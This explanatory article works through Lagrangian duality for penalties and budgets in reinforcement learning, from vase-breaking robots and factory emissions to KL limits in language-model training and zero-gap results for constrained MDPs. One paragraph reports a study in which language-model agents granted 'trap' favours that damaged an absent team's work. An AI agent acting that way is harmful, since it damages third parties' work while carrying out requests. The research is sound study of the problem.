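# Penalty coefficients and budgets: Lagrangian duality for cost and KL limits in reinforcement learning

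## What is the difference between charging an agent for a cost and limiting it?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number called the reward, and shifts its behaviour towards whatever brought more reward. Designers nearly always want something else as well. For example, a warehouse robot should move boxes fast without smashing things. The designer can charge the agent for damage, much as a carbon tax charges for emissions, by subtracting a fixed amount from the reward for each unit of damage. Alternatively, the designer can leave the reward alone and cap the total damage, much as a government can cap total emissions.

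Both ideas appear in one sentence of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), a paper that set much of the agenda for research on AI accidents. Its example is a robot that has to carry a box across a room with a vase of water in its path. If the robot is rewarded only for moving the box, it will probably knock over the vase. The paper suggests penalizing "change to the environment" or giving the agent a limited "budget" of impact. It then turns to defining "change", and does not discuss how the penalty and the budget relate.

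### Policies, returns and costs

A *policy* is the agent's rule for acting, which gives the probability of each action in each situation. For example, a policy might have a robot turn left at a doorway with probability 0.8. The *return* of a policy is the total reward it collects on average, usually with later rewards discounted. With a discount factor of 0.9, three rewards of 1 in a row are worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71. *Expected cost* is the same average total for a separate signal that records something unwanted. Without discounting, if each broken vase counts as 1, a robot that breaks two vases on half its trips and none on the others has an expected cost of 1 per trip.

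A *constrained Markov decision process*, or CMDP, is a sequential decision problem in which an agent must maximize a reward while keeping one or more expected costs under set limits. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2025) credits the framework to Eitan Altman's 1999 work and describes it as the prevalent formalism in safe reinforcement learning.

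Suppose the box-carrying robot has three policies to choose from, with these invented numbers:

| Route | Boxes per hour (return) | Vases broken per hour (cost) | Return minus 1 × cost | Return minus 2 × cost | Return minus 7 × cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight across | 10 | 2 | **8** | 6 | −4 |
| Slowly between the vases | 8 | 0.5 | 7.5 | **7** | 4.5 |
| Around by the wall | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | **5** |

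The best policy is to go straight across when the charge is one box per vase, to go slowly when it is two, and to keep to the wall when it is seven. A designer who instead sets a limit of half a vase per hour rules out going straight across, and going slowly is the better of the two remaining policies.

J(π) is the return of a policy π, and C(π) is its expected cost. The *penalty coefficient* λ is the charge per unit of cost, and the *budget* d is the limit on expected cost.

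- **Charge:** maximize J(π) − λ·C(π)
- **Limit:** maximize J(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d

A charge penalizes the tenth broken vase as much as the first, while a limit allows breakage up to d without penalty and forbids any beyond it. *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez et al., 2025) repeats an observation from earlier work that safety requirements tend to saturate, meaning that once a system meets the threshold, further reductions in cost do not make it any safer. Unlike a charge, a limit expresses this directly.

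The limit applies to the average cost, though, so a policy can satisfy C(π) ≤ d and still far exceed d in some runs. Kushwaha and colleagues distinguish this kind of budget from instantaneous constraints, which must hold at every time step. One of their examples is a robot arm's torque limit, since exceeding it even once can permanently damage the hardware. Engineers often enforce such constraints with an external safety filter, which neither λ nor d can replace.

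### Drift from a reference policy

With language models, the unwanted thing is usually drift. Reinforcement learning starts from a model that already writes well, and the *reference policy* is a frozen copy of such a model. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that it is often the supervised fine-tuned model, which has already learned from example answers.

*KL divergence* measures how far the trained policy has moved from that copy. For each answer the trained policy produces, the log-ratio is the logarithm of its probability under the trained policy minus the logarithm of its probability under the reference. The KL divergence is the average of this log-ratio over many such answers, measured in nats if the logarithms are natural. If the reference answers "yes" and "no" equally often and training pushes "yes" up to 90%, the divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5),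 or about 0.37 nats. If the trained policy always answers "yes", the divergence is about 0.69 nats.

KL is not a true distance, as Lambert points out in *Lecture 10* of his course on post-training. Swapping the two policies in the 90% example changes the figure to 0.51. KL can also be infinite, as when a policy sometimes answers "maybe" and the reference never does. Any positive charge or finite limit then rules that policy out. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds that language models rarely assign a probability of exactly zero to any token (a word or piece of a word), though whole sequences can be extremely unlikely.

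Writing π₀ for the reference policy, β for the coefficient and ε for the budget, the pair of problems has the same shape as before:

- **Charge:** maximize J(π) − β·KL(π‖π₀)
- **Limit:** maximize J(π) subject to KL(π‖π₀) ≤ ε

KL divergence is thus a kind of expected cost, with the log-ratio as the cost of each answer. Unusually for a cost, the log-ratio depends on the policy that produced the answer, whereas the cost of breaking a vase is the same whichever policy the agent follows.

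### Where each form occurs

Language-model training usually penalizes KL divergence rather than limiting it. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained GPT-2 against a reward model, a network that predicts which of several texts people will prefer. From each text's score they subtracted β times its log-ratio. They explained that this term keeps the outputs varied and keeps the policy within the range where the reward model's scores are meaningful. In their style tasks, the term also helped define the task, since the human raters judged only style and the KL term had to keep the text coherent and on topic. Sometimes they instead chose a target divergence (8 nats in one set of runs) and varied β until training reached it.

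KL penalties are still in use, though less uniformly. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the technical report on a large Chinese open-weight model, includes a penalty with coefficient β in the training objective and reports that different domains benefit from different strengths. In mathematics, a weak penalty or none can work better. Using none means setting β to zero, which amounts to an unlimited KL budget. Lambert describes a wider move away from the penalty in 2026. GLM-5 and Kimi K3 dropped the penalty to a reference model, and his own team dropped it from its recipe for terminal agents after finding that a small penalty made training collapses milder but also lowered the reward.

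Theoretical work on the same models often starts from the limit. Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, maximize expected reward subject to a KL limit that grows in proportion to the length of the text. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) sets a separate limit ε for each prompt and calls it an "information budget". Balasundaram and Rameshwar's β is the reciprocal of Ziegler's, so a larger β in their paper means more drift.

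Problems in safe reinforcement learning are normally stated with a limit. Spoor and colleagues give the example of a walking robot that has to respect torque limits and avoid collisions and falls. Their experiments use eight tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a standard set of simulated robots, with cost limits of 10 and 25 in the navigation tasks and 25 and 400 in the tasks that penalize speed. Many algorithms solve such problems by turning the limit into a charge.

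Work on side effects has mostly used penalties rather than limits, although an impact "budget" was suggested in 2016. In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) found that most proposals take the specified reward and subtract λ times the deviation of the world from some baseline, such as the state it would be in if the agent had done nothing. In *Conservative Agency*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) measure deviation by how much an action changes the agent's ability to pursue a set of other goals, which the experimenters can pick at random.

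*The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) gives a recent example of a charge. It concerns language-model agents that do favours for one another, including "trap" favours that can damage the work of an absent team. A penalty on harmful favours cut the rate of harm among the trap favours from 43.9% to 24.1%, but the share of favours that agents granted also fell, from 77.5% to 70.5%. The 24.1% harm rate resulted from the penalty, and nobody had chosen it as a target.

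### The Lagrangian

The link between the two forms is an expression from the eighteenth century, the *Lagrangian*:

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ·(C(π) − d)

It is the return minus λ times the amount by which cost exceeds the budget. Multiplying out the bracket gives

L(π, λ) = [J(π) − λ·C(π)] + λd

The expression in square brackets is the penalized objective from before. The remaining term, λd, does not contain π, so for a given λ it adds the same number to every policy's score and cannot change which policy scores highest. In the table, with λ = 2 and d = 0.5, the constant is 1, so the scores of 6, 7 and 5 become 7, 8 and 6, and going slowly still scores highest. Kushwaha and colleagues make the same point for several costs, each with its own coefficient. They also note that the penalized objective is the return under a modified reward, r − λc at each step, so an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm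 can maximize it. For KL divergence, the constant term is βε instead of λd.

For a fixed λ, the Lagrangian and the charge have the same best policies, but those policies may exceed the budget. With λ = 1, the best route still breaks two vases an hour, whatever the value of d. The Lagrangian also gives a policy that stays below the budget a credit of λ for each unit it leaves unspent. Classical penalty methods charge only for the violation, and *Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025), which argues for constraints wherever a requirement is non-negotiable, sets them aside for this reason. The term λd can be ignored only while λ is fixed. Algorithms that adjust λ during training do so by comparing cost with d, so the budget matters a great deal for them.

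### What the number means

A penalty coefficient is measured in return per unit of cost, which in the table is boxes per vase. Suppose the designer awards ten points per box instead of one. The returns become 100, 80 and 50, and the old coefficient of 2 now leaves 96, 79 and 50 after the penalty, so the robot goes straight across again. To restore the careful route, the coefficient also has to rise tenfold, to 20, but the budget of half a vase doesn't need to change.

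Turner's later thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), states the general rule that multiplying both the reward and the coefficient λ of his side-effect penalty by c leaves the optimal policy unchanged. *Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) similarly divides its KL-penalized objective by the reward scale a, so that only the ratio λ/a remains. Lindner and colleagues say the coefficient performs a "unit-conversion" between deviation and reward. Ramirez and colleagues write that a coefficient "has no meaning on its own", while a constraint level is in the units of the quantity it constrains.

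So you learn very little from hearing that someone trained with β = 0.1 unless you also know the scale of the reward. Ziegler and colleagues normalized their reward model to have mean 0 and variance 1 on texts from the reference policy, so β = 0.1 subtracts a tenth of a standard deviation of reward per nat of KL divergence. Turner and colleagues divided their penalty by the agent's total ability to pursue the other goals. Reaching the target ended the episode and removed all of that ability, so the net reward for success was exactly 1 − λ. With λ above 1, the agent never finished its task.

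### From a limit back to a charge

The best policy under a charge is also the best policy under some limit. Let d be the cost of the best policy under some λ. Any policy with a higher return and no higher cost would score better under the same charge, so no such policy exists. The best policy under λ therefore also solves the limited problem with budget d. Lindner and colleagues have this in mind when they describe λ as the multiplier on "an implied set of constraints".

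Designers usually know the limit they want and have to find the penalty coefficient that produces it. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) says of the KL penalty and the KL limit that "these two forms are equivalent", with the coefficient as the Lagrange multiplier. *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (2026) is slightly more careful and describes the solution for the case where the constraint is active, meaning that the best policy uses the whole budget.

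For a budget of half a vase an hour, any coefficient between 4/3 and 6 gives the right route. A budget of three vases restricts nothing, so the matching coefficient is zero. For a budget of one vase, no coefficient picks out a route that breaks exactly one. Below 4/3 the robot breaks two vases an hour, and above 4/3 it breaks half a vase or none. At 4/3 the straight and slow routes tie.

When a single right coefficient exists, it is the budget's shadow price, the extra return that a slightly looser budget would allow. It is less obvious than the algebra suggests that every budget has such a coefficient, or that anyone can find it with reasonable effort. Spoor and colleagues quote an earlier judgment that finding it "can be as hard as solving the RL problem itself".

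## What does a penalty coefficient tell you about a budget?

Suppose an agent schedules a small factory and has three plans to choose from. The return is profit in thousands of dollars a day, and the cost is tonnes of carbon emitted. The numbers are invented.

| Plan | Emissions (cost) | Profit (return) | Score at λ = 0.8 | Score at λ = 1 | Score at λ = 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay shut | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | **0** |
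| Run by day | 4 | 5 | 1.8 | **1** | −0.2 |
| Run round the clock | 10 | 10 | **2** | 0 | −3 |

Running by day scores 5 − 4λ, which beats staying shut when λ is below 1.25. Running round the clock scores 10 − 10λ, which beats running by day when λ is below 5/6. The agent therefore stays shut when λ is above 1.25, runs by day when it is between 5/6 and 1.25, and runs round the clock when it is below 5/6.

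At λ = 1 the agent runs by day and emits 4 tonnes. No plan that emits 4 tonnes or less earns more, so running by day would also be the best plan under a limit of 4 tonnes.

### Everett's theorem

A policy that is optimal under a penalty is also optimal under some budget. If λ ≥ 0 and π_λ maximizes J(π) − λ·C(π), then π_λ is optimal for the budget d = C(π_λ). Hugh Everett published this theorem in 1963 in *Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Method for Solving Problems of Optimum Allocation of Resources*.

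The proof needs only one inequality. Since π_λ has the highest penalized score, every policy π satisfies

J(π) ≤ J(π_λ) + λ·[C(π) − C(π_λ)]

If π costs no more than π_λ, the last term is zero or negative, so J(π) can't exceed J(π_λ).

The argument assumes almost nothing about the problem. It doesn't need convexity, which here means roughly that the agent can blend any two options and do at least as well as their average. Everett allowed any objective over "any set whatever", with limits on any finite number of other quantities. The set can be three factory plans or all possible settings of a neural network's weights. The cost can be KL divergence, even though its log-ratio depends on the policy itself.

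The theorem does require an exact maximizer, and a policy that only comes close to the maximum has a weaker guarantee. Brooks and Geoffrion (1966), in *Finding Everett's Lagrange Multipliers by Linear Programming*, pointed out that Everett had implicitly assumed that an exact maximizer exists for every non-negative coefficient. The theorem also goes from the coefficient to the budget, so someone who trains with λ = 1 learns which budget they have solved only afterwards, by measuring the policy's cost.

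Everett called his method "fail-safe" because it may not find a solution, but any solution it finds is correct. *A Note on the “Fail-Safe” Properties of the “Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Method”*, a 1965 letter to the same journal, disputed the word using simple problems in which only the objective is non-convex. Each penalized problem is easy to solve, but according to the letter there was no apparent way to combine the answers into even a reasonable approximation. The theorem still holds, so every answer is optimal for its own budget. However, that may not be the budget anyone wanted, and some budgets have no corresponding coefficient.

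### The frontier and its slope

Considering all budgets at once helps relate a coefficient to a price. The *return–cost frontier*, R*(d), is the highest return that any policy with cost at most d can reach. For the factory, it is 0 for budgets below 4 tonnes, 5 for budgets from 4 to just under 10 tonnes, and 10 for budgets of 10 tonnes or more. The frontier never falls as d grows, because every policy that fits a budget also fits any larger one.

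In *Convex Optimization*, Boyd and Vandenberghe describe this curve as the optimal value of a "perturbed problem", which has slightly looser or tighter limits. They minimize where reinforcement learning maximizes, so their signs are reversed.

Take a coefficient λ whose best policy costs exactly d. By Everett's theorem, R*(d) is the return of that policy. Now pick any other budget d′ and put the best policy for d′ into the inequality from the proof. Its cost is at most d′, so

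R*(d′) ≤ R*(d) + λ·(d′ − d)

On a graph, the right-hand side is a straight line with slope λ. It touches the frontier at d, and the frontier never rises above it.

If the frontier is smooth at d, only one line can do this, the tangent. Loosening the budget by a small amount t gains at most λt, so the gain per unit is at most λ. Tightening it by t loses at least λt, so the loss per unit is at least λ. On a smooth curve the two rates approach the same number as t shrinks, namely the slope of the curve. That number can be neither above λ nor below it, so

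slope of R* at d = λ

This slope is the budget's *shadow price*. The proof is Boyd and Vandenberghe's, apart from the signs. They assume *strong duality*, which here means that the highest value of the Lagrangian at λ equals R*(d). This holds for any coefficient whose best policy has a cost of exactly d.

Many textbooks use calculus instead. *Lagrangian Methods for Constrained Optimization*, an appendix to a book on sharing network bandwidth, writes the best value as the Lagrangian at the optimum and differentiates it with respect to the budget. Changing the budget also changes the solution and the coefficient. The change in the solution has no first-order effect on the value, because the Lagrangian is flat at its maximum. The change in the coefficient has none either, because the coefficient multiplies the unspent budget, which is zero. That leaves only the direct effect of the budget, which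 is λ. This derivation explains more than the inequality does, but it needs more assumptions. *Shadow Prices and Lagrangian Duality*, a set of lecture notes, states them in full, including a unique solution and a unique multiplier that both vary smoothly with the budget.

In the bandwidth problem, the price is close to the gain from a small increase in supply but overstates the gain from a large one. A user with weight w gets a benefit of w·ln(x) from x units of bandwidth, so at a charge of λ per unit, the best amount for that user is w/λ. At a charge of 0.5, two users with weights 1 and 3 take 2 and 6 units, so 0.5 is the shadow price when the network has 8 units to share. A ninth unit raises the best total benefit by 4·ln(9/8), or about 0.47, slightly less than the price. Doubling the supply to 16 units raises it by about 2.8, less than the 4 you get by multiplying the eight extra units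 by 0.5. The gap grows because each further unit is worth less than the one before.

Boyd and Vandenberghe explain that a large multiplier guarantees that tightening the limit will hurt, and a small one guarantees that loosening it won't help much. But a large multiplier does not guarantee that loosening the limit will help a lot, and a small one does not guarantee that tightening it will do little harm. The factory is an extreme case. At a budget of 4 tonnes, λ = 1 is a valid multiplier, yet a fifth tonne adds nothing because the agent has no plan that uses it. The inequality still holds there. Raising the budget to 10 tonnes can gain at most 6 (it gains 5), and cutting it to zero must lose at least 4 (it loses 5).

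### Reading the multiplier as a price

Economists have long interpreted multipliers as prices. In the lecture notes' example of a firm with a limited stock of raw material, the shadow price is the most the firm would pay for one more unit. *Optimization with an equality constraint*, an economics tutorial, uses the example of a firm that must use equal amounts of two inputs. An inspector offers to overlook a small violation ε in return for a bribe. The most the firm will pay is the resulting increase in its profit, which is about λε. With the tutorial's sample numbers, λ is 1/3.

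Shadow prices are most useful for comparing several budgets. Van Roy and Mason's course notes give the example of a plant that makes cars and trucks. One extra percentage point of metal-stamping capacity adds about $0.681 million in profit, compared with $0.092 million for engine assembly. If both expansions need the same investment, the firm should expand metal stamping.

*CLAUSE* (2025) applies the same idea to an AI system that answers questions using a knowledge graph, a network of linked facts. The system has three budgets, for the links it brings in, the steps it takes, and the tokens it uses. The paper shows that, under standard regularity conditions, each optimal multiplier equals the extra accuracy from loosening its budget by one unit. For example, if accuracy ran from 0 to 1 and the multiplier for steps were 0.02, allowing one more step on average would raise accuracy by about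 two percentage points.

This interpretation requires λ to be the *optimal* multiplier for the budget. Someone who sets λ = 0.02 by hand has only chosen how much reward they are willing to give up to reduce the cost or KL by one unit. That rate matches the actual marginal reward from a larger budget when the budget equals the cost or KL of the resulting policy, provided training found the true maximum and the frontier is smooth there.

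### Budgets that do not bind

Suppose the factory may emit 12 tonnes. The agent runs round the clock, emits 10 and leaves 2 unused. A thirteenth tonne would change nothing, so the price of this budget is zero. The general rule is *complementary slackness*. If π* is the best policy within the budget and λ is the matching multiplier, then

λ·(d − C(π*)) = 0

Either the coefficient is zero or the policy uses the whole budget. By strong duality, the highest value of the Lagrangian is R*(d), which equals J(π*). The Lagrangian of π* is J(π*) + λ·(d − C(π*)), and it can't exceed that highest value, so the second term can't be positive. Neither λ nor the unused budget d − C(π*) is negative, so their product must be zero.

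Everett originally asked for coefficients whose best policy uses every budget exactly. Brooks and Geoffrion found this too strict when some limits have no effect, so they let a policy use less than all of any budget whose coefficient is zero. They also noted that the relaxed version amounts to finding a *saddle point* of the Lagrangian, where no other policy makes the Lagrangian larger and no other non-negative coefficients make it smaller.

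The converse of this rule is false, because a policy can use its whole budget even when the multiplier is zero. An exercise in Lee (2026), *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, is to minimize x² subject to x ≥ 0. The solution, x = 0, lies on the limit but would be the same without it. Loosening the limit gains nothing, and the multiplier is zero.

A charge is a price for the amount that the resulting plan emits, not for every budget under which that plan is best. At λ = 0.5 the factory runs round the clock and emits 10 tonnes, so 0.5 is a price for a 10-tonne budget. It isn't the price of a 12-tonne budget, even though running round the clock is also the best plan under that limit.

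### Raising the coefficient never raises the cost

It seems obvious that a higher charge should lead to a lower cost, or at least not to a higher one. For exact maximizers this is a theorem, and again it needs no convexity. Let λ₁ be the lower coefficient and λ₂ the higher one. Let π₁ and π₂ be their best policies, with returns J₁ and J₂ and costs C₁ and C₂. Each policy scores at least as well as the other under its own coefficient:

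- J₁ − λ₁C₁ ≥ J₂ − λ₁C₂
- J₂ − λ₂C₂ ≥ J₁ − λ₂C₁

When you add the two lines, the returns cancel, and what remains rearranges to

(λ₂ − λ₁)·(C₁ − C₂) ≥ 0

The first factor is positive, so C₂ is at most C₁. If several policies tie for the best score, the result holds whichever one the agent picks.

Rearranging the same two lines separately shows that the lost return, J₁ − J₂, lies between λ₁·(C₁ − C₂) and λ₂·(C₁ − C₂). Return therefore never rises either, and the return lost per unit of cost saved lies between the two coefficients. For example, when the factory's charge goes from 0.8 to 1, the agent gives up 5 in profit to save 6 tonnes, or about 0.83 per tonne.

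This gives an easy check on real training runs. If an agent trained with λ = 2 incurs more cost than one trained with λ = 1, and the difference is too large to be measurement noise, at least one run did not find its best policy. The same check works for KL divergence under two values of β, as long as both runs use the same reward and reference policy.

Economists call this result the law of demand. Blume's encyclopedia entry *Duality* derives it for a consumer who reaches a fixed level of satisfaction as cheaply as possible. If the consumer buys bundle x at prices p and bundle y at prices q, then (p − q)·(x − y) ≤ 0. When only one price changes, the quantity of that good can't move in the same direction as its price.

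With several costs, each with its own coefficient, the same inequality holds for all of them together. Raising one coefficient never raises the cost it applies to, but it can raise the others. Suppose a robot has a noisy route that uses little energy and a quiet one that uses a lot. Raising the noise coefficient can make it switch to the quiet route, which increases its energy use even though the energy coefficient hasn't changed. A designer with several budgets therefore can't set the coefficients one at a time and expect the earlier ones to stay right.

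### Many coefficients for one cost, and sudden jumps

Emissions never rise as the coefficient increases, but they can stay the same over a wide range of coefficients. For any coefficient between 5/6 and 1.25, the factory runs by day and emits 4 tonnes. Raising the coefficient from 0.85 to 1.2, an increase of about 40%, therefore does not change the factory's behaviour.

At the upper end of that range, 1.25, the line through the day plan also passes through the plan of staying shut, so 1.25 is the profit lost per tonne if the budget shrinks from 4 to zero. At the lower end, 5/6, the line passes through the round-the-clock plan, so 5/6 is the profit gained per tonne if the budget grows from 4 to 10. Any line with a slope in between touches the frontier at 4 and stays above it elsewhere. Blume likewise says that for concave functions, which bend downwards everywhere, the slope of the touching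 line is unique exactly where the function is differentiable. At a kink there is a range of slopes, so there is no single price.

At the edges of the range, by contrast, a small change in λ has a large effect. With λ = 0.83 the factory emits 10 tonnes, and with λ = 0.84 it emits 4. Raising the coefficient by about 1% cuts emissions by 60% and halves the profit. The best penalized score hardly shows this change, falling only from 1.70 to 1.64. The two plans score almost the same near the threshold, so a slight change in λ can switch which one is best. Anyone who tunes λ should therefore track cost and return separately.

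The bandwidth problem has no such jumps. Total use is the sum of the weights divided by λ, so raising λ by 1% cuts use by about 1%. *Lagrangian Methods for Constrained Optimization* compares λ to a knob that you turn until the limit is met exactly. This works for bandwidth because use falls continuously from infinity to zero as λ rises, so every budget is met by some value of λ. In the factory problem, adjusting λ can produce only three levels of use.

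Everett had left the choice of each new coefficient largely to guesswork, at least for problems with several limits. Brooks and Geoffrion looked for a better way to choose it, with discrete problems like the factory's in mind. Their method treats the plans found so far as if the agent could blend them, solves the resulting linear program (a problem with only straight-line relationships) and uses its shadow price as the next coefficient.

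Suppose the factory has a limit of 4 tonnes and the search has found only the two extremes, staying shut and running round the clock. Blending them earns 1 of profit per tonne, so the next coefficient is 1. At λ = 1 the best plan is to run by day, which emits exactly 4 tonnes, so the search ends. With a limit of 7 tonnes the first step is the same, but the day plan is now under the limit, so the method adds it to the blend and gets a new coefficient of 5/6. At that coefficient, running by day and running round the clock tie, so the penalty gives the agent no reason to prefer either, even though the day plan is 3 tonnes under the limit and the round-the-clock plan is 3 tonnes over.

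## When does every budget have exactly one matching coefficient?

With a limit of 7 tonnes, running the factory by day (4 tonnes, profit 5) tied with running it round the clock (10 tonnes, profit 10). But the factory could toss a coin each morning to choose between them. It would then average 7 tonnes and a profit of 7.5 a day, while the best fixed plan within the limit earns 5.

Coin tosses matter even more if the day plan is less profitable. Suppose it earns 3 instead of 5. Running by day now beats staying shut only when λ is below 3/4, and it beats running round the clock only when λ is above 7/6. No λ meets both conditions, so no charge makes the agent run by day. Yet running by day is the best plan under a limit of 4 tonnes without a coin toss.

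### The duality gap

The *dual function* g(λ) is the highest value that any policy gives the Lagrangian at the coefficient λ:

g(λ) = max over π of [J(π) − λ·(C(π) − d)]

For every penalty coefficient, the maximum of the Lagrangian over all policies is an upper bound on R*(d), the best return within the budget d. The policy that achieves R*(d) has cost at most d, so its Lagrangian is at least R*(d), and the maximum can't be smaller. The *duality gap* is the difference between the lowest of these bounds and R*(d). Strong duality means that the gap is zero.

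Each policy's Lagrangian is a straight line in λ, and g(λ) is the height of the highest line at λ. The maximum of a set of straight lines is always convex. Every local minimum of g is therefore a global minimum, however irregular the policies are, and anyone who can compute g can find its minimum by moving λ in the direction that lowers g.

For the factory with the weaker day plan and a budget of 4 tonnes, the three lines are:

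- **Stay shut:** 4λ
- **Run by day:** 3
- **Run round the clock:** 10 − 6λ

The highest line falls until λ = 1 and then rises, so the lowest value of g is 4. The best plan within the budget earns 3, so the duality gap is 1. The day plan's line stays at 3 for every λ and is never the highest, so no coefficient makes that plan optimal.

### How randomizing closes the gap

If the factory runs round the clock on 40% of days and stays shut on the rest, it emits an average of 4 tonnes a day and earns an average of 4. These earnings equal the lowest value of g, so the duality gap is zero.

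On a graph of return against cost, randomizing between two plans reaches every point on the straight line between them. Adding all such points lifts the frontier to its *concave hull*, the lowest concave curve that never drops below it. Here the hull rises in a straight line from the origin to a profit of 10 at 10 tonnes, then stays flat.

The height of the hull at d is also the minimum of the dual function. For a given λ, g(λ) is the height at d of the lowest line of slope λ that stays on or above the whole frontier. Minimizing this height over λ brings the line down until it touches the hull at d. The duality gap is therefore the vertical distance between the frontier and its hull. For the factory without a coin, the gap is 1 at a budget of 4 tonnes and 6 at a budget of 9 tonnes, where the hull is at 9 and the best plan still earns 3.

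This assumes that the limit applies to average emissions. If each day's emissions were limited to 4 tonnes, the factory could never run round the clock, so flipping a coin would not help and the gap would stay at 1.

### What a matching coefficient does and doesn't settle

Four claims about a budget's matching coefficient hold under different conditions: that it exists, that it is unique, that it fixes the cost the agent incurs, and that maximizing the Lagrangian gives a policy within the budget. People who speak of "the right coefficient" often assume all four.

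A matching coefficient exists if the frontier is concave and *Slater's condition* holds, meaning that some policy stays strictly below the budget. At any point inside its range, a concave curve has a straight line that touches it from above, and the slope of that line is the coefficient λ. Slater's condition ensures that the budget d lies inside the range and not at its left-hand end. It also limits how large λ can be. If some policy has return J₀ and a cost that is s below the budget, the line must pass through or above that policy's point, so λ is at most (R*(d) − J₀)/s.

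A budget of zero fails Slater's condition whenever costs can't be negative. Suppose the best return at budget d is √d, which has infinite slope at zero. With any coefficient λ, the agent still incurs a cost of 1/(4λ²), so no finite coefficient brings the cost down to zero. The duality gap is still zero, because the bound g(λ) = 1/(4λ) approaches zero as λ grows, though no finite λ attains it.

The matching coefficient is unique if the frontier is smooth at the budget d, because a kink allows a range of slopes. A matching coefficient determines the cost if the frontier is *strictly* concave, meaning it has no straight stretches. The touching line then meets the frontier only at d, so every best policy for that coefficient has cost exactly d. If d lies on a straight stretch, the line touches the frontier all along it, so policies with different costs tie.

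The original factory, where the day plan earns 5, shows how these properties come apart once the agent may toss coins:

| Budget (tonnes) | Matching coefficients | Average emissions of the best policies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.25 or more | 0 (at exactly 1.25, anything from 0 to 4) |
| 4 | 5/6 to 1.25 | 4, except at the two ends of the range |
| 7 | 5/6 only | Anything from 4 to 10 |
| 12 | 0 only | 10 |

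At 7 tonnes exactly one coefficient matches, but an agent that maximizes profit minus 5/6 per tonne may well emit 10.

### Why constrained decision processes have no gap

In reinforcement learning, policies are usually randomized already, but randomizing separately at each step differs from choosing one policy at random at the start and following it throughout. The return is also not a concave function of the policy.

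A robot moves down a corridor with two doors. It earns 1 if it turns right at both, and it reaches the second door only if it turned right at the first. A policy that always turns right earns 1, and a policy that always turns left earns 0. The policy halfway between them turns right with probability 1/2 at each door and earns 1/4 on average, which is less than 1/2, the midpoint of the other two policies' earnings. If the robot instead tosses a fair coin once at the start to choose between always turning right and always turning left, it earns 1/2 on average.

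A single policy can match that coin toss by turning right with probability 1/2 at the first door and always turning right at the second. This works because only the always-right policy reaches the second door.

The *occupancy measure* makes the trick general. It is the discounted share of time that a policy spends in each pair of state s and action a:

ρ(s, a) = (1 − γ) · Σₜ γᵗ · P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

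Here γ is the discount factor, and the factor 1 − γ makes the shares add up to 1. The return is the sum of ρ(s, a)·r(s, a) over all pairs, divided by 1 − γ. Expected cost has the same form with c in place of r. Both are linear in ρ but not in the policy.

Occupancy measures also form a convex set, so any weighted average of two of them is also an occupancy measure. Szepesvári (2020) shows why for problems with finitely many states and actions in the blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*. The time spent in each state must equal the time that flows into it from the starting distribution and from other states. These conditions are linear equations, so a weighted average of two solutions is another solution. Any non-negative solution is the occupancy measure of the policy that takes action a in state s with probability ρ(s, a) divided by the sum of ρ(s, ·) over all actions. In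 the corridor, this rule gives 1/2 at the first door and 1 at the second.

Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, used these facts to prove that CMDPs have no gap. Their theorem covers any finite number of costs. With one cost, the proof goes as follows:

1. Take two budgets, d₁ and d₂, with best policies π₁ and π₂ and occupancy measures ρ₁ and ρ₂.
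2. Pick a weight α between 0 and 1. Because occupancy measures form a convex set, some policy has the occupancy measure αρ₁ + (1 − α)ρ₂.
3. Return and cost are linear in the occupancy measure. So this policy costs at most αd₁ + (1 − α)d₂ and returns exactly αR*(d₁) + (1 − α)R*(d₂).
4. The best policy for the blended budget does at least as well, so R*(αd₁ + (1 − α)d₂) ≥ αR*(d₁) + (1 − α)R*(d₂).

The inequality in step 4 is the definition of a concave frontier. Together with Slater's condition, it gives strong duality. Blending occupancy measures makes the CMDP's frontier concave, as the coin toss did for the factory's, but the agent doesn't need to remember the result of a toss.

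Besides Slater's condition, Paternain and colleagues assume bounded rewards and a discount factor below 1. These bounds let them swap the infinite sum over time with the average over runs, and so write the return as a weighted sum over ρ. They also assume that the agent can use any randomized policy, but a neural network can represent only some of these policies.

The return and all the costs must also share one discount factor, because each discount factor has its own occupancy measure. Szepesvári cites Eugene Feinberg's 2000 theorem that, with enough limits, each with its own discount factor, even checking whether the agent can meet them all is NP-hard. Nobody knows an efficient general method for NP-hard problems, and few people expect one to exist.

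Some designers would rather not randomize. Szepesvári gives the example of a website that rolls a die to choose what each customer sees, which makes any one decision hard to explain or reproduce. But the best deterministic policy within the limits may be far worse than the best randomized one, and checking whether any deterministic policy meets the limits is again NP-hard. In a finite CMDP with n limits, some optimal policy randomizes in at most n states, so with a single budget the agent never needs to randomize in more than one state.

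### Straight stretches are the normal case

In a CMDP with finitely many states and actions, the frontier consists of straight stretches joined at kinks, like the factory's. Almost every budget that restricts the agent lies on a sloping stretch, so it has exactly one matching coefficient, but that coefficient does not determine the cost. A budget at a kink has a range of matching coefficients, and any coefficient strictly inside that range does determine the cost.

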